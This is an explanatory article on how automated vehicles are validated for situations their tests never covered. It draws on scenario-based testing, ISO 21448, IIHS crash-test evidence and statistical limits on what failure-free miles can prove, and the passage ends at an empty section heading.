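# Validating automated vehicles for situations they were never tested in

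## What it means to validate an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle drives itself for long stretches with no human at the controls. Validating one means gathering enough evidence that it will be acceptably safe on the roads where people will use it. The evidence comes from crash laboratories, test tracks, simulators, supervised test drives and the records of vehicles already in service. Governments increasingly write rules about validation. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which include a shared validation method, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026).

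After testing ends, an automated vehicle meets situations that no test contained. How much this matters depends on what the tests examined. When a car body hits a concrete barrier, the metal folds according to its shape, its stiffness and the energy of the impact, so an engineer who has measured this at one speed can work out a good deal about a slightly lower speed or a slightly heavier car. Driving software, however, may receive a camera image of a flooded road that looks much like wet asphalt. Whether the vehicle stops, slows or drives in depends on how the software classifies the surface, and a thousand successful drives in the rain do not establish how it will classify a flooded road.

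### The system, its domain and its risk

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task for sustained periods. Developers design each ADS for an operational design domain (ODD), meaning certain roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD and the ADS must detect when it reaches them. It must then try to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The original text lists seven kinds of condition the ADS must detect, including rain and snow, fog, light and lane markings. Standing water is not listed, though the wording allows for other conditions.

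An ODD limits the situations a vehicle can meet but does not list them. "City streets by day, below 50 km/h" still allows a mattress in the lane, a parade or a burst water main. A public road is therefore an open domain, a setting whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) attributes this uncertainty to the world in which the vehicle drives, so a system of hand-written rules would face it too. Machine learning adds other problems, such as large changes in output after slight changes in input.

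Verification checks a system against its written requirements. If the specification requires a stop for a pedestrian at 40 km/h, testers stage that situation and measure whether the vehicle stops. Validation assesses whether a system that meets its requirements is safe enough in real use, and so also whether the requirements were the right ones. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) notes in a footnote that nobody can write a complete set of requirements for the higher levels of automation. An ADS can therefore meet its whole specification and still be unsafe in a situation the specification omits, such as a flood.

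Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after all safety measures and tests. Nolte and colleagues argue that in an open domain developers can reduce this risk but never remove it, which leaves the question of how much is acceptable. The European Commission's rules compare an ADS with manually driven vehicles in comparable services, and suggest an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. That figure is an average over everything the vehicle meets, and a vehicle with a low average risk can still fail every time in one rare situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) calls such an average macroscopic risk and distinguishes it from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario.

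### A cut-in, from words to numbers

A scenario describes the road, the other road users and how they move during a stretch of driving. Testers write scenarios at several levels of detail, using names that Menzel and colleagues introduced. A functional scenario is written in words, for example "a car in the next lane of a motorway moves into the automated vehicle's lane, a short distance ahead". Experts can discuss a scenario in this form, but it isn't detailed enough for a simulator to run.

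To define a logical scenario, testers choose the quantities that matter and give each a range. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses three for a cut-in: the gap when the other car cuts in, the automated vehicle's speed, and the other car's speed as a fraction of the automated vehicle's. The ranges might be 5 to 40 metres, 60 to 120 km/h and 0.6 to 1.0. A concrete scenario has one value for each quantity, such as 12 metres, 90 km/h and 0.8.

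Now there is something to check. The automated vehicle closes on the other car at 18 km/h, or 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 seconds. The European Commission's rules require an ADS to avoid the crash whenever the time to collision exceeds a threshold, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The values in the rules follow this formula:

threshold = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

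Here v is the closing speed and β is the braking deceleration, which is 6 m/s² for a vehicle with seated and belted passengers. The ADS has ρ = 0.1 seconds to begin braking, and the brakes take τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. At 5 m/s the threshold is 0.67 seconds, so a collision in this test would be a clear failure.

One gap and two initial speeds don't fully describe a real cut-in. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) replays one from a public dataset of drives by Waymo, a robotaxi company. The other car began its lane change 12.0 metres ahead of the Waymo vehicle, entered the lane at 7.6 metres and finished at 5.0 metres, all within 2.5 seconds. Its driver braked while merging. The closing speed rose from 3.0 to 4.4 m/s and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds before the Waymo vehicle braked and restored the margin.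 A description by one gap and two initial speeds would leave out the other driver's braking. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) found that the choice of parameters significantly changed the outcomes of simulations.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses of a "concrete" scenario. It can mean a test case before anyone runs it, with starting positions and models of how the road users will behave, or the full course of events afterwards. One test case can lead to many courses of events because the automated driving system's own actions affect what happens. For example, if a new software version brakes half a second earlier, everything after that may differ.

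To get from scenarios to risk, one also needs to know how often each comes up. The operational profile is the set of probabilities with which different scenarios occur in real service. With it, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the chance θ that an ADS fails in a randomly chosen scenario as a sum over scenario types:

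θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

Each p is the share of scenarios that belong to a type, and each numbered θ is the probability of failure within that type. Suppose cut-ins make up 2% of all scenarios and the ADS fails in one of every 100,000 cut-ins. They contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the total. Staging ten thousand cut-ins on a test track helps estimate the failure rate but not the 2% share. This is one reason coverage, the share of a chosen list or parameter space that the tests have exercised, can't be converted into residual risk.

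### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The flooded road is dangerous even when every part of the vehicle works. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that SOTIF concerns incomplete requirements and technical limitations, which may cause hazardous behaviour only in a specific circumstance, called the triggering condition. The flood is the triggering condition if the specification never mentions standing water or if the sensors cannot measure its depth.

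ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. An ordinary cut-in that the ADS handles well is known and safe, while a cut-in on ice that the developers have found it handles badly is known and unsafe. The other two areas contain unknown scenarios, both safe and unsafe. Examples of these can only be given in hindsight, because a scenario must be known before anyone can name it. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), SOTIF's originality lies in explicitly addressing scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

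The aim is to shrink both unsafe areas. When developers know of an unsafe scenario, they can improve the system or restrict its use, for instance by taking icy roads out of the ODD, and then evaluate the remaining risk. They must discover unknown unsafe scenarios before they can do this, and long drives in real traffic help them find some. Others will remain undiscovered. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard calls for statistics-based testing to show that the risk from these is low enough.

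Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes unnecessarily and risks a rear-end collision. Dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year gives the average distance human drivers travel between such collisions. Unintended braking must happen no more often than these collisions do. This target and a statistical model determine how long the test drives must be. The calculation doesn't require a list of the things that might trigger the brake, so it can help assess the risk from unknown causes.

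In drawings of the four areas, size represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. One common hazard can pose more risk than a thousand that each occur once in a century, so shrinking the unsafe area may not make the vehicle much safer. The standard also doesn't define how small the unsafe area must be. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it provides no figures such as the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, and instead suggests 16 methods of evaluating residual risk. The developer has to argue that the unsafe area is small enough and keep checking that argument against experience after release.

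### Three meanings of "unseen"

An unseen scenario is a situation that a vehicle encounters in service but that no pre-release test represented. Unseen scenarios vary widely in how much they differ from the tested ones.

The unseen situation closest to the tests is a new parameter value in a known type of scenario. For example, testers may have run a cut-in at gaps of 10 and 15 metres, and on the road one happens at 12. Gaps and speeds vary continuously, so almost every real cut-in differs at least slightly from those tested. A cut-in at 3 metres differs more, because it is below the tested range. To address such cases, the European Commission's rules advise manufacturers not to limit the parameters of critical scenarios to values already on record.

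A new combination consists of elements that testers have covered only separately, such as a cut-in, fog, a bend and temporary lane markings. Ten features with five settings each allow 5¹⁰ combinations, about 9.8 million, and testers will leave out most of them. These omissions are harmless if the elements do not affect one another, but some do. Fog, for example, can delay detection of a car that is cutting in.

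The situations furthest from those tested belong to a type of scenario that nobody listed. Neurohr and colleagues define a logical scenario as a map from a parameter space to concrete scenarios. The cut-in above has a space of three dimensions, none of which is water depth, so a simulator that draws values from that space will never produce a flood. Developers will learn that floods are missing only if somebody thinks of them or a vehicle encounters one.

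Whether an untested situation is a new type of scenario or only a new value of a known parameter depends on how the developers chose to describe scenarios. Once they add water depth as a parameter, with zero as its usual value, the next flood is only a new value. A claim to have tested every type of scenario therefore covers only the types on the developers' list.

### What extrapolation needs

Extrapolation means inferring how a vehicle will perform in untested conditions from how it performed in tested ones. It requires a link between the two, and some links justify extrapolating further beyond the tested conditions than others.

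Random sampling supports the broadest conclusions about untested situations. If the tests are a random draw from the operational profile, and the profile stays stable, the failure rate in the tests estimates the failure rate in service, much as a poll estimates a vote. Testers do not need a list of scenarios, because even types that nobody thought of enter the sample in proportion to their frequency. But the result is an average, so ten thousand random trips may bound the overall failure rate without including a single flood. Zhao and colleagues, who treat test driving as such a sample, add that the usual calculations assume a constant chance of failure and independence between events. Software updates and changing surroundings can violate both assumptions.

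Automated vehicles may themselves change the profile of situations they encounter. Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo vehicles with 3,172 ahead of human-driven ones in the same recordings. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo vehicles and 9.57 metres for the others, and most of the difference remained at matched speeds. But gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of Waymo vehicles (9.1% of cut-ins) than ahead of human-driven ones (14.4%). Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo vehicles' caution or trusting their brakes, but the reason can't be determined from the recordings. Whatever the reason, a developer who took the profile of cut-ins from human traffic would be sampling from the wrong distribution.

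Monotonicity means that a system that passes a test will also pass every easier test of the same kind. If it held for cut-ins, an ADS that handled a gap of 7 metres would also handle gaps of 8, 12 and 40 metres, so one hard test could replace many easier ones. This helps only where cases can be ranked by difficulty, and a cut-in and a flood cannot be ranked against each other. Even where cases can be ranked, monotonicity is an assumption, because the software may classify the scene at 12 metres differently from the scene at 7.

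A physical law can support a stronger inference from tested to untested cases, because the same equation applies to both. The energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 60 km/h has four times the energy it has at 30. In the cut-in formula for an ADS, the term v / 2β follows from the laws of motion, so it holds at untested speeds as long as the tyres grip. The 0.1 seconds for starting to brake, however, assume that the software has detected the car and classified it as a hazard. The rules require the software to do this in all environmental conditions, but the laws of motion don't guarantee that it will in fog. A crash test doesn't depend on software in this way, so physics almost entirely determines the result.

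## Why laboratory crash tests predict real crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, has rated new cars by crashing them since 1995. A rating is usually based on a single crash. The ratings still predict fairly well which drivers survive real crashes, even though these happen at other speeds and angles, against other vehicles, and with people of all sizes on board.

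### From impact to rating

In the moderate overlap frontal test, a car travels at 64 km/h into a fixed barrier with a face of aluminium honeycomb, which crushes a little like the front of another car. The barrier overlaps only 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side. The forces resemble those of an off-centre head-on crash between two cars of equal weight. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. Since 2022, a dummy the size of a small woman or a twelve-year-old has sat behind it.

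*Impact of Speeds on Drivers and Vehicles* (Kim, Kelley-Baker and colleagues, 2021) gives the timing of events in a crash test of a 2010 Honda CR-V. The seat belt tightened after 24 milliseconds and the airbag deployed after 54. At 88 milliseconds the dummy's face pressed into the full airbag, and at about 150 milliseconds the dummy began to rebound.

Sensors in the driver dummy record 32 measurements, including the acceleration of the head, the force in the neck, the compression of the chest and the loads on the legs. For the head, engineers calculate the head injury criterion (HIC):

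HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here, *a* is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), between the times t₁ and t₂. Engineers choose the window of up to 15 milliseconds that gives the highest HIC. The CR-V dummy's HIC was 548, which corresponds to about 67 g for 15 milliseconds. The limit for a good head rating is 560.

An injury-risk curve converts a measurement like this into the probability of an injury. Researchers base the curves and limits on experiments, some of them with cadavers or volunteers. IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation 2.0 Rating Guidelines* (2024) set the border between good and acceptable at a 5% risk of a knee, thigh or hip injury, and between marginal and poor at 25%. Even a good result leaves some risk. Kim and colleagues used curves from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to estimate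 the CR-V driver's overall risk of a serious injury at 15%.

The dummy represents one size of person in one position. Someone shorter, sitting closer to the wheel, may be badly injured in a crash that produces low readings on the dummy. So engineers also measure how far the footwell, brake pedal and dashboard moved towards the driver and how much the door opening narrowed. They study high-speed film and mark a car down if, for example, the steering column moved too far or a door opened.

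Penalty points combine all this into one rating. A good result in any category adds no points. An acceptable structure adds 4 points and an acceptable head and neck result adds 2, for example, while a poor result in either adds 20. A total of up to 5 is rated good, 6 to 10 acceptable, 11 to 24 marginal, and anything higher poor. A car with an acceptable structure, an acceptable head and neck result, and good results elsewhere would total 6 points and be rated acceptable overall.

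### Why one impact stands for many

A moving car has kinetic energy ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. The 1,710 kg CR-V had about 274 kilojoules at 64 km/h. Because energy is conserved, nearly all of this had to go elsewhere in the crash, mostly into bending metal and crushing the barrier.

In the frontal test of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), a car hits a rigid, full-width barrier at 56 km/h. By the same equation, the IIHS impact at 64 km/h involves 31% more energy for the same car, since (64/56)² = 1.31.

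A crash with less energy can be harder on the seat belts and airbags if the car stops in a shorter distance. A car that stops from speed v over a distance d has an average deceleration of v²/2d. Suppose the offset crash at 64 km/h stops the car in 1 metre, and the full-width crash at 56 km/h stops it in 0.7 metres because the whole front resists. The average deceleration is then about 16 g in the offset crash and 18 g in the slower full-width crash. Neither test can replace the other because, according to IIHS, the offset test demands more of the car's structure and the full-width test more of its restraints.

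Conservation of momentum explains how a fixed barrier can stand in for another car. When two identical cars meet head-on at the same speed, their momenta cancel and both stop, so each must absorb its own energy, much as it would against a barrier. Conservation of momentum also predicts the result when the weights differ. If a 1,500 kg car and a 2,000 kg car collide head-on at 64 km/h each and stay together, they move off at 9 km/h in the heavier car's direction. The lighter car's velocity changes by 73 km/h and the heavier car's by 55 km/h. This is why IIHS warns against comparing frontal ratings across weight classes. Its side ratings can be compared across classes because the same moving barrier hits every vehicle.

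A few quantities therefore describe most of what matters in a crash: the speeds and masses, the place and angle of contact, and the shape and stiffness of whatever the car hits. The car's response also involves little decision-making. Its metal buckles under a load regardless of whether a barrier or a delivery van applies it, and the triggering of the belts and airbags depends on a few physical signals. In the CR-V, the airbag deployed 8 to 10 milliseconds earlier at higher speeds.

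Crash severity mostly rises with speed, so a car that protects its driver at 64 km/h will usually do so in the same kind of crash at 50 km/h. Driving software lacks this kind of regularity, so passing a harder test does not mean it will pass an easier one. Kim and colleagues tested how protection changes as speed rises by crashing three CR-Vs of the same model year, each at a different speed.

| | 64 km/h | 80 km/h | 90 km/h |
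|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, relative to 64 km/h | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| HIC over 15 milliseconds | 548 | 1,780 | 2,399 |
| Movement of the brake pedal | 4 cm | 18 cm | 36 cm |
| Chest compression | 27 mm | 30 mm | 29 mm |
| Load index, lower right shin | 0.92 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| Risk of serious injury | 15% | 59% | 78% |
| Overall rating | good | poor | poor |

The risk of serious injury rose at each step, but some readings did not. The shin load was highest in the middle test. Chest compression barely changed because the steering wheel had moved upwards and the airbag pressed mainly on the head and neck.

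That movement of the wheel also explains the jump from 15% to 59%. At 80 km/h the dummy's head went through the airbag and struck the wheel. The structure still rated good at that speed, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2021), which ran the tests with IIHS and a dummy manufacturer. An engineer who knew only the energy would have predicted a worse crash, but not this failure. A crash test is therefore a much more reliable guide to milder impacts than to harsher ones.

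In *How the 64.4km/h (40mi/h) Frontal Offset ... Crash Test Relates to Real-World Crash Severity*, Aylor, Nolan and colleagues compared 232 crash tests with offset crashes on US roads between 1997 and 2004. They measured severity by delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact, which investigators estimate from the damage. Almost 80% of the serious injuries and just over 60% of the deaths occurred at or below the average delta-V for the test. The estimates are rough, ranging from 27 to 74 km/h for vehicles that had all gone through the same test, largely because the method assigned generic stiffness values to whole classes of vehicle.

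### Evidence from the road

If laboratory tests reproduce the physics of real crashes, drivers of better-rated cars should survive more often. The most direct comparison is between two similar vehicles that hit each other head-on, since both go through much the same crash. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, found that the odds of death in such crashes were about 74% lower for the driver of a good-rated vehicle than for the driver of a poor-rated one. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 28% to 91%. The analysis used 12 years of fatal crash records and controlled for vehicle weight and the driver's age and sex, according to IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004). Using 14 years of crash data, IIHS now reports that the driver of a good-rated vehicle is 46% less likely to die in a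 head-on crash with a similar vehicle.

Farmer's other results were weaker. For all two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles, the reduction was 34% and not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because a frontal test is less relevant to a car hit from the side. The link between ratings and deaths also varied across vehicle groups and was not significant in some. Good-rated vehicles generally had fewer deaths per registered vehicle than poor-rated ones, but the two middle ratings did not always fall in between.

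The evidence for the side test is stronger. In the original version of the test, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) compared 72 groups of vehicles. All had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so the results exclude the benefit of simply fitting airbags. In left-side crashes that the police recorded between 2000 and 2009, 92 of every 100,000 drivers of good-rated vehicles died, against 347 for poor-rated ones. After adjustment for age, sex, vehicle type and weight, the risk of death was 70% lower in good-rated vehicles than in poor-rated ones, 64% lower in acceptable ones and 49% lower in marginal ones.

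When Teoh and Lund then included all the components of the rating in one model, only the structure rating significantly predicted deaths. The dummy's readings added little, which supports measuring the car as well as the dummy. Teoh and Arbelaez (2022), in *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and ... driver death risk*, looked at the B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors. Drivers had a 30% lower risk of death on the road for every 10 cm less that the B-pillar intruded in the test.

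A strong passenger compartment should help in other crashes too. Teoh and Lund found that vehicles with good side ratings had 53% to 65% lower death rates per registered vehicle in frontal, rear, far-side and other crashes. This is weaker evidence than the 70% figure because rates per registered vehicle also depend on how often people crash. Safer drivers or better stability control could account for some of the difference.

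IIHS's other frontal rating comes from the small overlap test, in which only 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found a modest link between this rating and driver deaths. In frontal crashes, the driver's risk of death was 12% lower in cars rated good than in cars rated poor. It was 11% lower in cars rated acceptable and 5% lower in cars rated marginal, but the 5% difference was not statistically significant.

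These figures cover all frontal crashes, because federal databases don't identify small overlap ones. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), small overlap crashes account for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate overlap ratings. If the whole benefit came from a quarter of the deaths, the reduction within that quarter would be about 48%. This rough calculation shows how a test can be a good predictor of the kind of crash it simulates but a rather poor one of frontal crashes in general.

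Most of this research comes from IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its tests work, but there is some outside support. NHTSA (1994) found a statistically significant correlation between NCAP results and the risk of death for belted drivers in real head-on collisions. However, *U.S. Consumer Crash Test Results and Injury Risk in Police-Reported Crashes* found only weak correlations between frontal tests and injury risk, and suggested this was because police reports describe injuries in too little detail. That explanation is plausible, since deaths are easier to count reliably than injuries, but the evidence for the ratings is still stronger for deaths than for injuries.

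The most recent estimates come from Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*. They compared death rates in good-rated vehicles with those in all lower-rated vehicles combined. In vehicles rated good in the moderate overlap test, the death rate was 19% lower for belted occupants and 44% lower for unbelted ones. In vehicles rated good in the side test, it was 47% and 58% lower, respectively. They calculate that improvements in response to five IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. To reach this total, they credit IIHS with improvements that federal rules and other tests may also have encouraged, and they use death rates that are not adjusted for driver age or vehicle weight.

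### Where good ratings did not carry over

By 2012 virtually all vehicles earned good ratings in the 40% overlap crash test. IIHS then introduced the small overlap test, at the same speed and so with the same energy. Only about 10% of the first vehicles tested earned good ratings, and 40% were rated poor. The main energy-absorbing parts of a car lie in the middle half of its front, so an impact on the outer quarter largely bypasses them and the force goes into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet.

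Carmakers responded by strengthening their vehicles, and most soon earned good ratings. In 2016, to check whether the passenger's side had improved too, IIHS ran the mirror image of the test on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Its *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's passenger side had 33 cm more intrusion than its driver's side, and its door opened.

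The same physics applies to both sides of a car, so any mistake in predicting passenger-side results from driver-side tests would have come from assuming that the car was symmetrical. The RAV4 and Nissan Rogue had visible differences between the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical with their bumper covers removed, but they too performed worse on the passenger side. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only. The Buick Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, but the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags.

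In the same study, IIHS repeated the older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. Many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left test the other side of the car at this overlap. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to strengthen both sides for it.

Moving the dummy can change a crash test's result. IIHS kept the same impact in its moderate overlap test but put a second dummy behind the driver. *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* reports that none of the five small cars earned a good rating. In all of them, the rear dummy slid under its lap belt, which rode up onto the abdomen. *Honda Accord shines while other midsize cars struggle in rear-seat safety test* reports that only the Accord, among seven midsize cars, was rated good. Protection in the front seats had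 improved for years without similar improvement in the back.

A harsher side test also revealed differences between vehicles that the original test had not shown. In 2021 IIHS raised the weight of the moving barrier from about 1,500 to 1,900 kg and its speed from 50 to 60 km/h. These changes increased the impact energy by a factor of (1,900/1,500) × (60/50)² = 1.82. All 20 small SUVs in IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) had good ratings in the original test. In the new test, one was rated good, nine acceptable, eight marginal and two poor.

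Energy was only part of the reason. The new barrier also bends around the B-pillar, as real SUVs do, and pushes in the doors on either side, so a strong pillar is no longer enough. Larger vehicles did better. IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports good ratings for most of that class, though six models were marginal. Nobody could have predicted from the original ratings which vehicles had more protection than the old test required, because all of them had earned the top grade.

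### Designing to the test

These failures all occur because carmakers know that buyers consult ratings, so they design vehicles with the tests in mind. When side testing began in 2003, about one vehicle in five earned a good rating, and now nearly all do. Much of the improvement is real. When IIHS (2026) crashed a 1996 Chevrolet Blazer into a 2026 one, the older car's passenger compartment collapsed around the dummy, while the newer one's remained intact.

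But designing to a test can weaken the link between results in the test and performance in similar, untested crashes. If the test crashes only the driver's side into a barrier, a carmaker with a limited budget strengthens that side. Driver-side performance, which was reasonable evidence about the passenger's side before the test existed, is then worse evidence, although the physics of the crash hasn't changed.

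Better protection in crashes that resemble a test also means that a larger share of the remaining injuries comes from other crashes. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* describes a sample of frontal crashes in which only 6% of the occupants had been in full-width impacts like those in NCAP. The magazine attributes this to decades of designing for that test. Kim and colleagues cite a similar shift for the moderate overlap test. A 1998 study found that it represented about 80% of real crashes with serious injuries, but a 2019 analysis of good-rated vehicles alone put the share at just over 50%.

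IIHS uses those remaining injuries to choose its next test. Small overlap crashes stood out among the injuries in good-rated cars, which led to the 2012 test. The 2016 comparison led to passenger-side ratings in 2017. Most fatal side crashes in good-rated vehicles were more severe than the original side test, so IIHS made the test harsher. Each correction came after people had died in crashes that the existing tests did not represent. The process works because there are fairly few ways to hit a car and each new test covers a range of similar impacts.

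Within a family of similar crashes, a single test crash supports predictions about thousands of others. The prediction becomes doubtful when the impact is more severe, the force takes another path or the person sits elsewhere. Crash tests also don't measure how likely a vehicle is to crash. Teoh and Lund divided deaths by crashes in their main analysis to remove differences in how often vehicles crash. The body of an automated vehicle can earn the same ratings for the same reasons, but its driving needs separate evidence. Experiments have found driving software that passes a hard test and fails an easier one.

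## What failure-free miles can prove

The most direct way to get evidence about an automated vehicle's safety is to drive it on public roads and count what goes wrong. If the test drives resemble future service, the count includes hazards that nobody thought to list. But road deaths are so rare that a vehicle could go for years without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

### From no deaths to a limit on the death rate

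Suppose every mile carries the same small probability p of a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Setting this chance to 5% gives np = 2.996. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is therefore

p ≈ 3 / n

A vehicle with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. The same formula works for injuries or any other event. After a million miles without an injury, for example, the upper limit on the injury rate is three per million miles.

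*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Showing that the cars match the human rate takes much less driving for more common events, with 3.9 million miles needed for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

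Koopman and Wagner (2016) did a similar calculation for New York's 13,437 medallion taxis in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. The taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes involving death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. An automated taxi would need 401 million miles without such a crash to show that it matches that rate. The benchmark is uncertain because it rests on only seven crashes. A fleet averaging anywhere from 3 to 14 such crashes a year over the long run could plausibly have had seven in one year.

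Even a safe vehicle may not complete 275 million miles without a death. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of doing so, one twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A single death does not show that the vehicle is worse than human drivers, but it raises the distance needed for the same claim to about 435 million miles.

### Why showing an improvement takes billions of miles

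To show that a vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers, testers must record enough deaths to distinguish the difference from chance. A count of x deaths typically varies by about √x. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 1.25x deaths, so the gap to detect is 0.25x. For 95% confidence, the gap must exceed 1.645√x, which requires about 43 deaths. At the vehicle's rate of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes about 5 billion miles.

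A vehicle that is 20% safer would have only an even chance of passing this test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising its chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or 518 years with the same hundred cars. If the vehicle were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. The human benchmark would also keep changing during the test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

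*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like this one use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy makes little difference in the 20% case, with its 43 or more deaths, but it matters for large improvements. For a vehicle 90% safer than human drivers, the formula behind the 11 billion miles gives only about 70 million, which can't be right because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million.

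Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could drive such distances before release. At the time, Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles, and its successor, Waymo, had passed 20 million by 2020. A commercial fleet of 2,500 vehicles, each driven as much as those in the hypothetical fleet of 100, could cover 275 million miles in six months. But those vehicles would already be in service, so the public would bear the risk that the test was meant to measure.

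### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical airliner systems have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The limit is strict, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

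Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no idea of how often the software fails. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a one-in-eleven chance of running another 10,000. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion was even.

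Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it first failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel until the first failure would still take 114 years.

Some researchers use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The European Commission's indicative figure for automated vehicles, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, is exactly at that threshold. By the 3/n formula, demonstrating that rate would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars running day and night. Carmakers can, however, accumulate hours faster than aircraft makers because they can deploy many more vehicles.

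Fixing faults as they appear does not greatly reduce the testing needed. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from a program with six known bugs and found that it would need 23 fixes to reach aircraft standards. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

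Redundancy could make a very low failure rate easier to demonstrate, but only if the redundant systems fail independently. If two such systems each fail on one demand in 10,000, both will fail together on one in 100 million, and testers only have to verify the one-in-10,000 figure. However, Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for any program. A flooded road could be such an input for two separately developed perception systems.

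Engineers can often make a physical structure, such as a car's crash structure, stronger than necessary and infer that it will withstand ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually allows no such inference, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. The same argument applies to driving software.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. What testing can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, but the results then depend more on whether the test set-up is trustworthy.

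### What a software release or a new city changes

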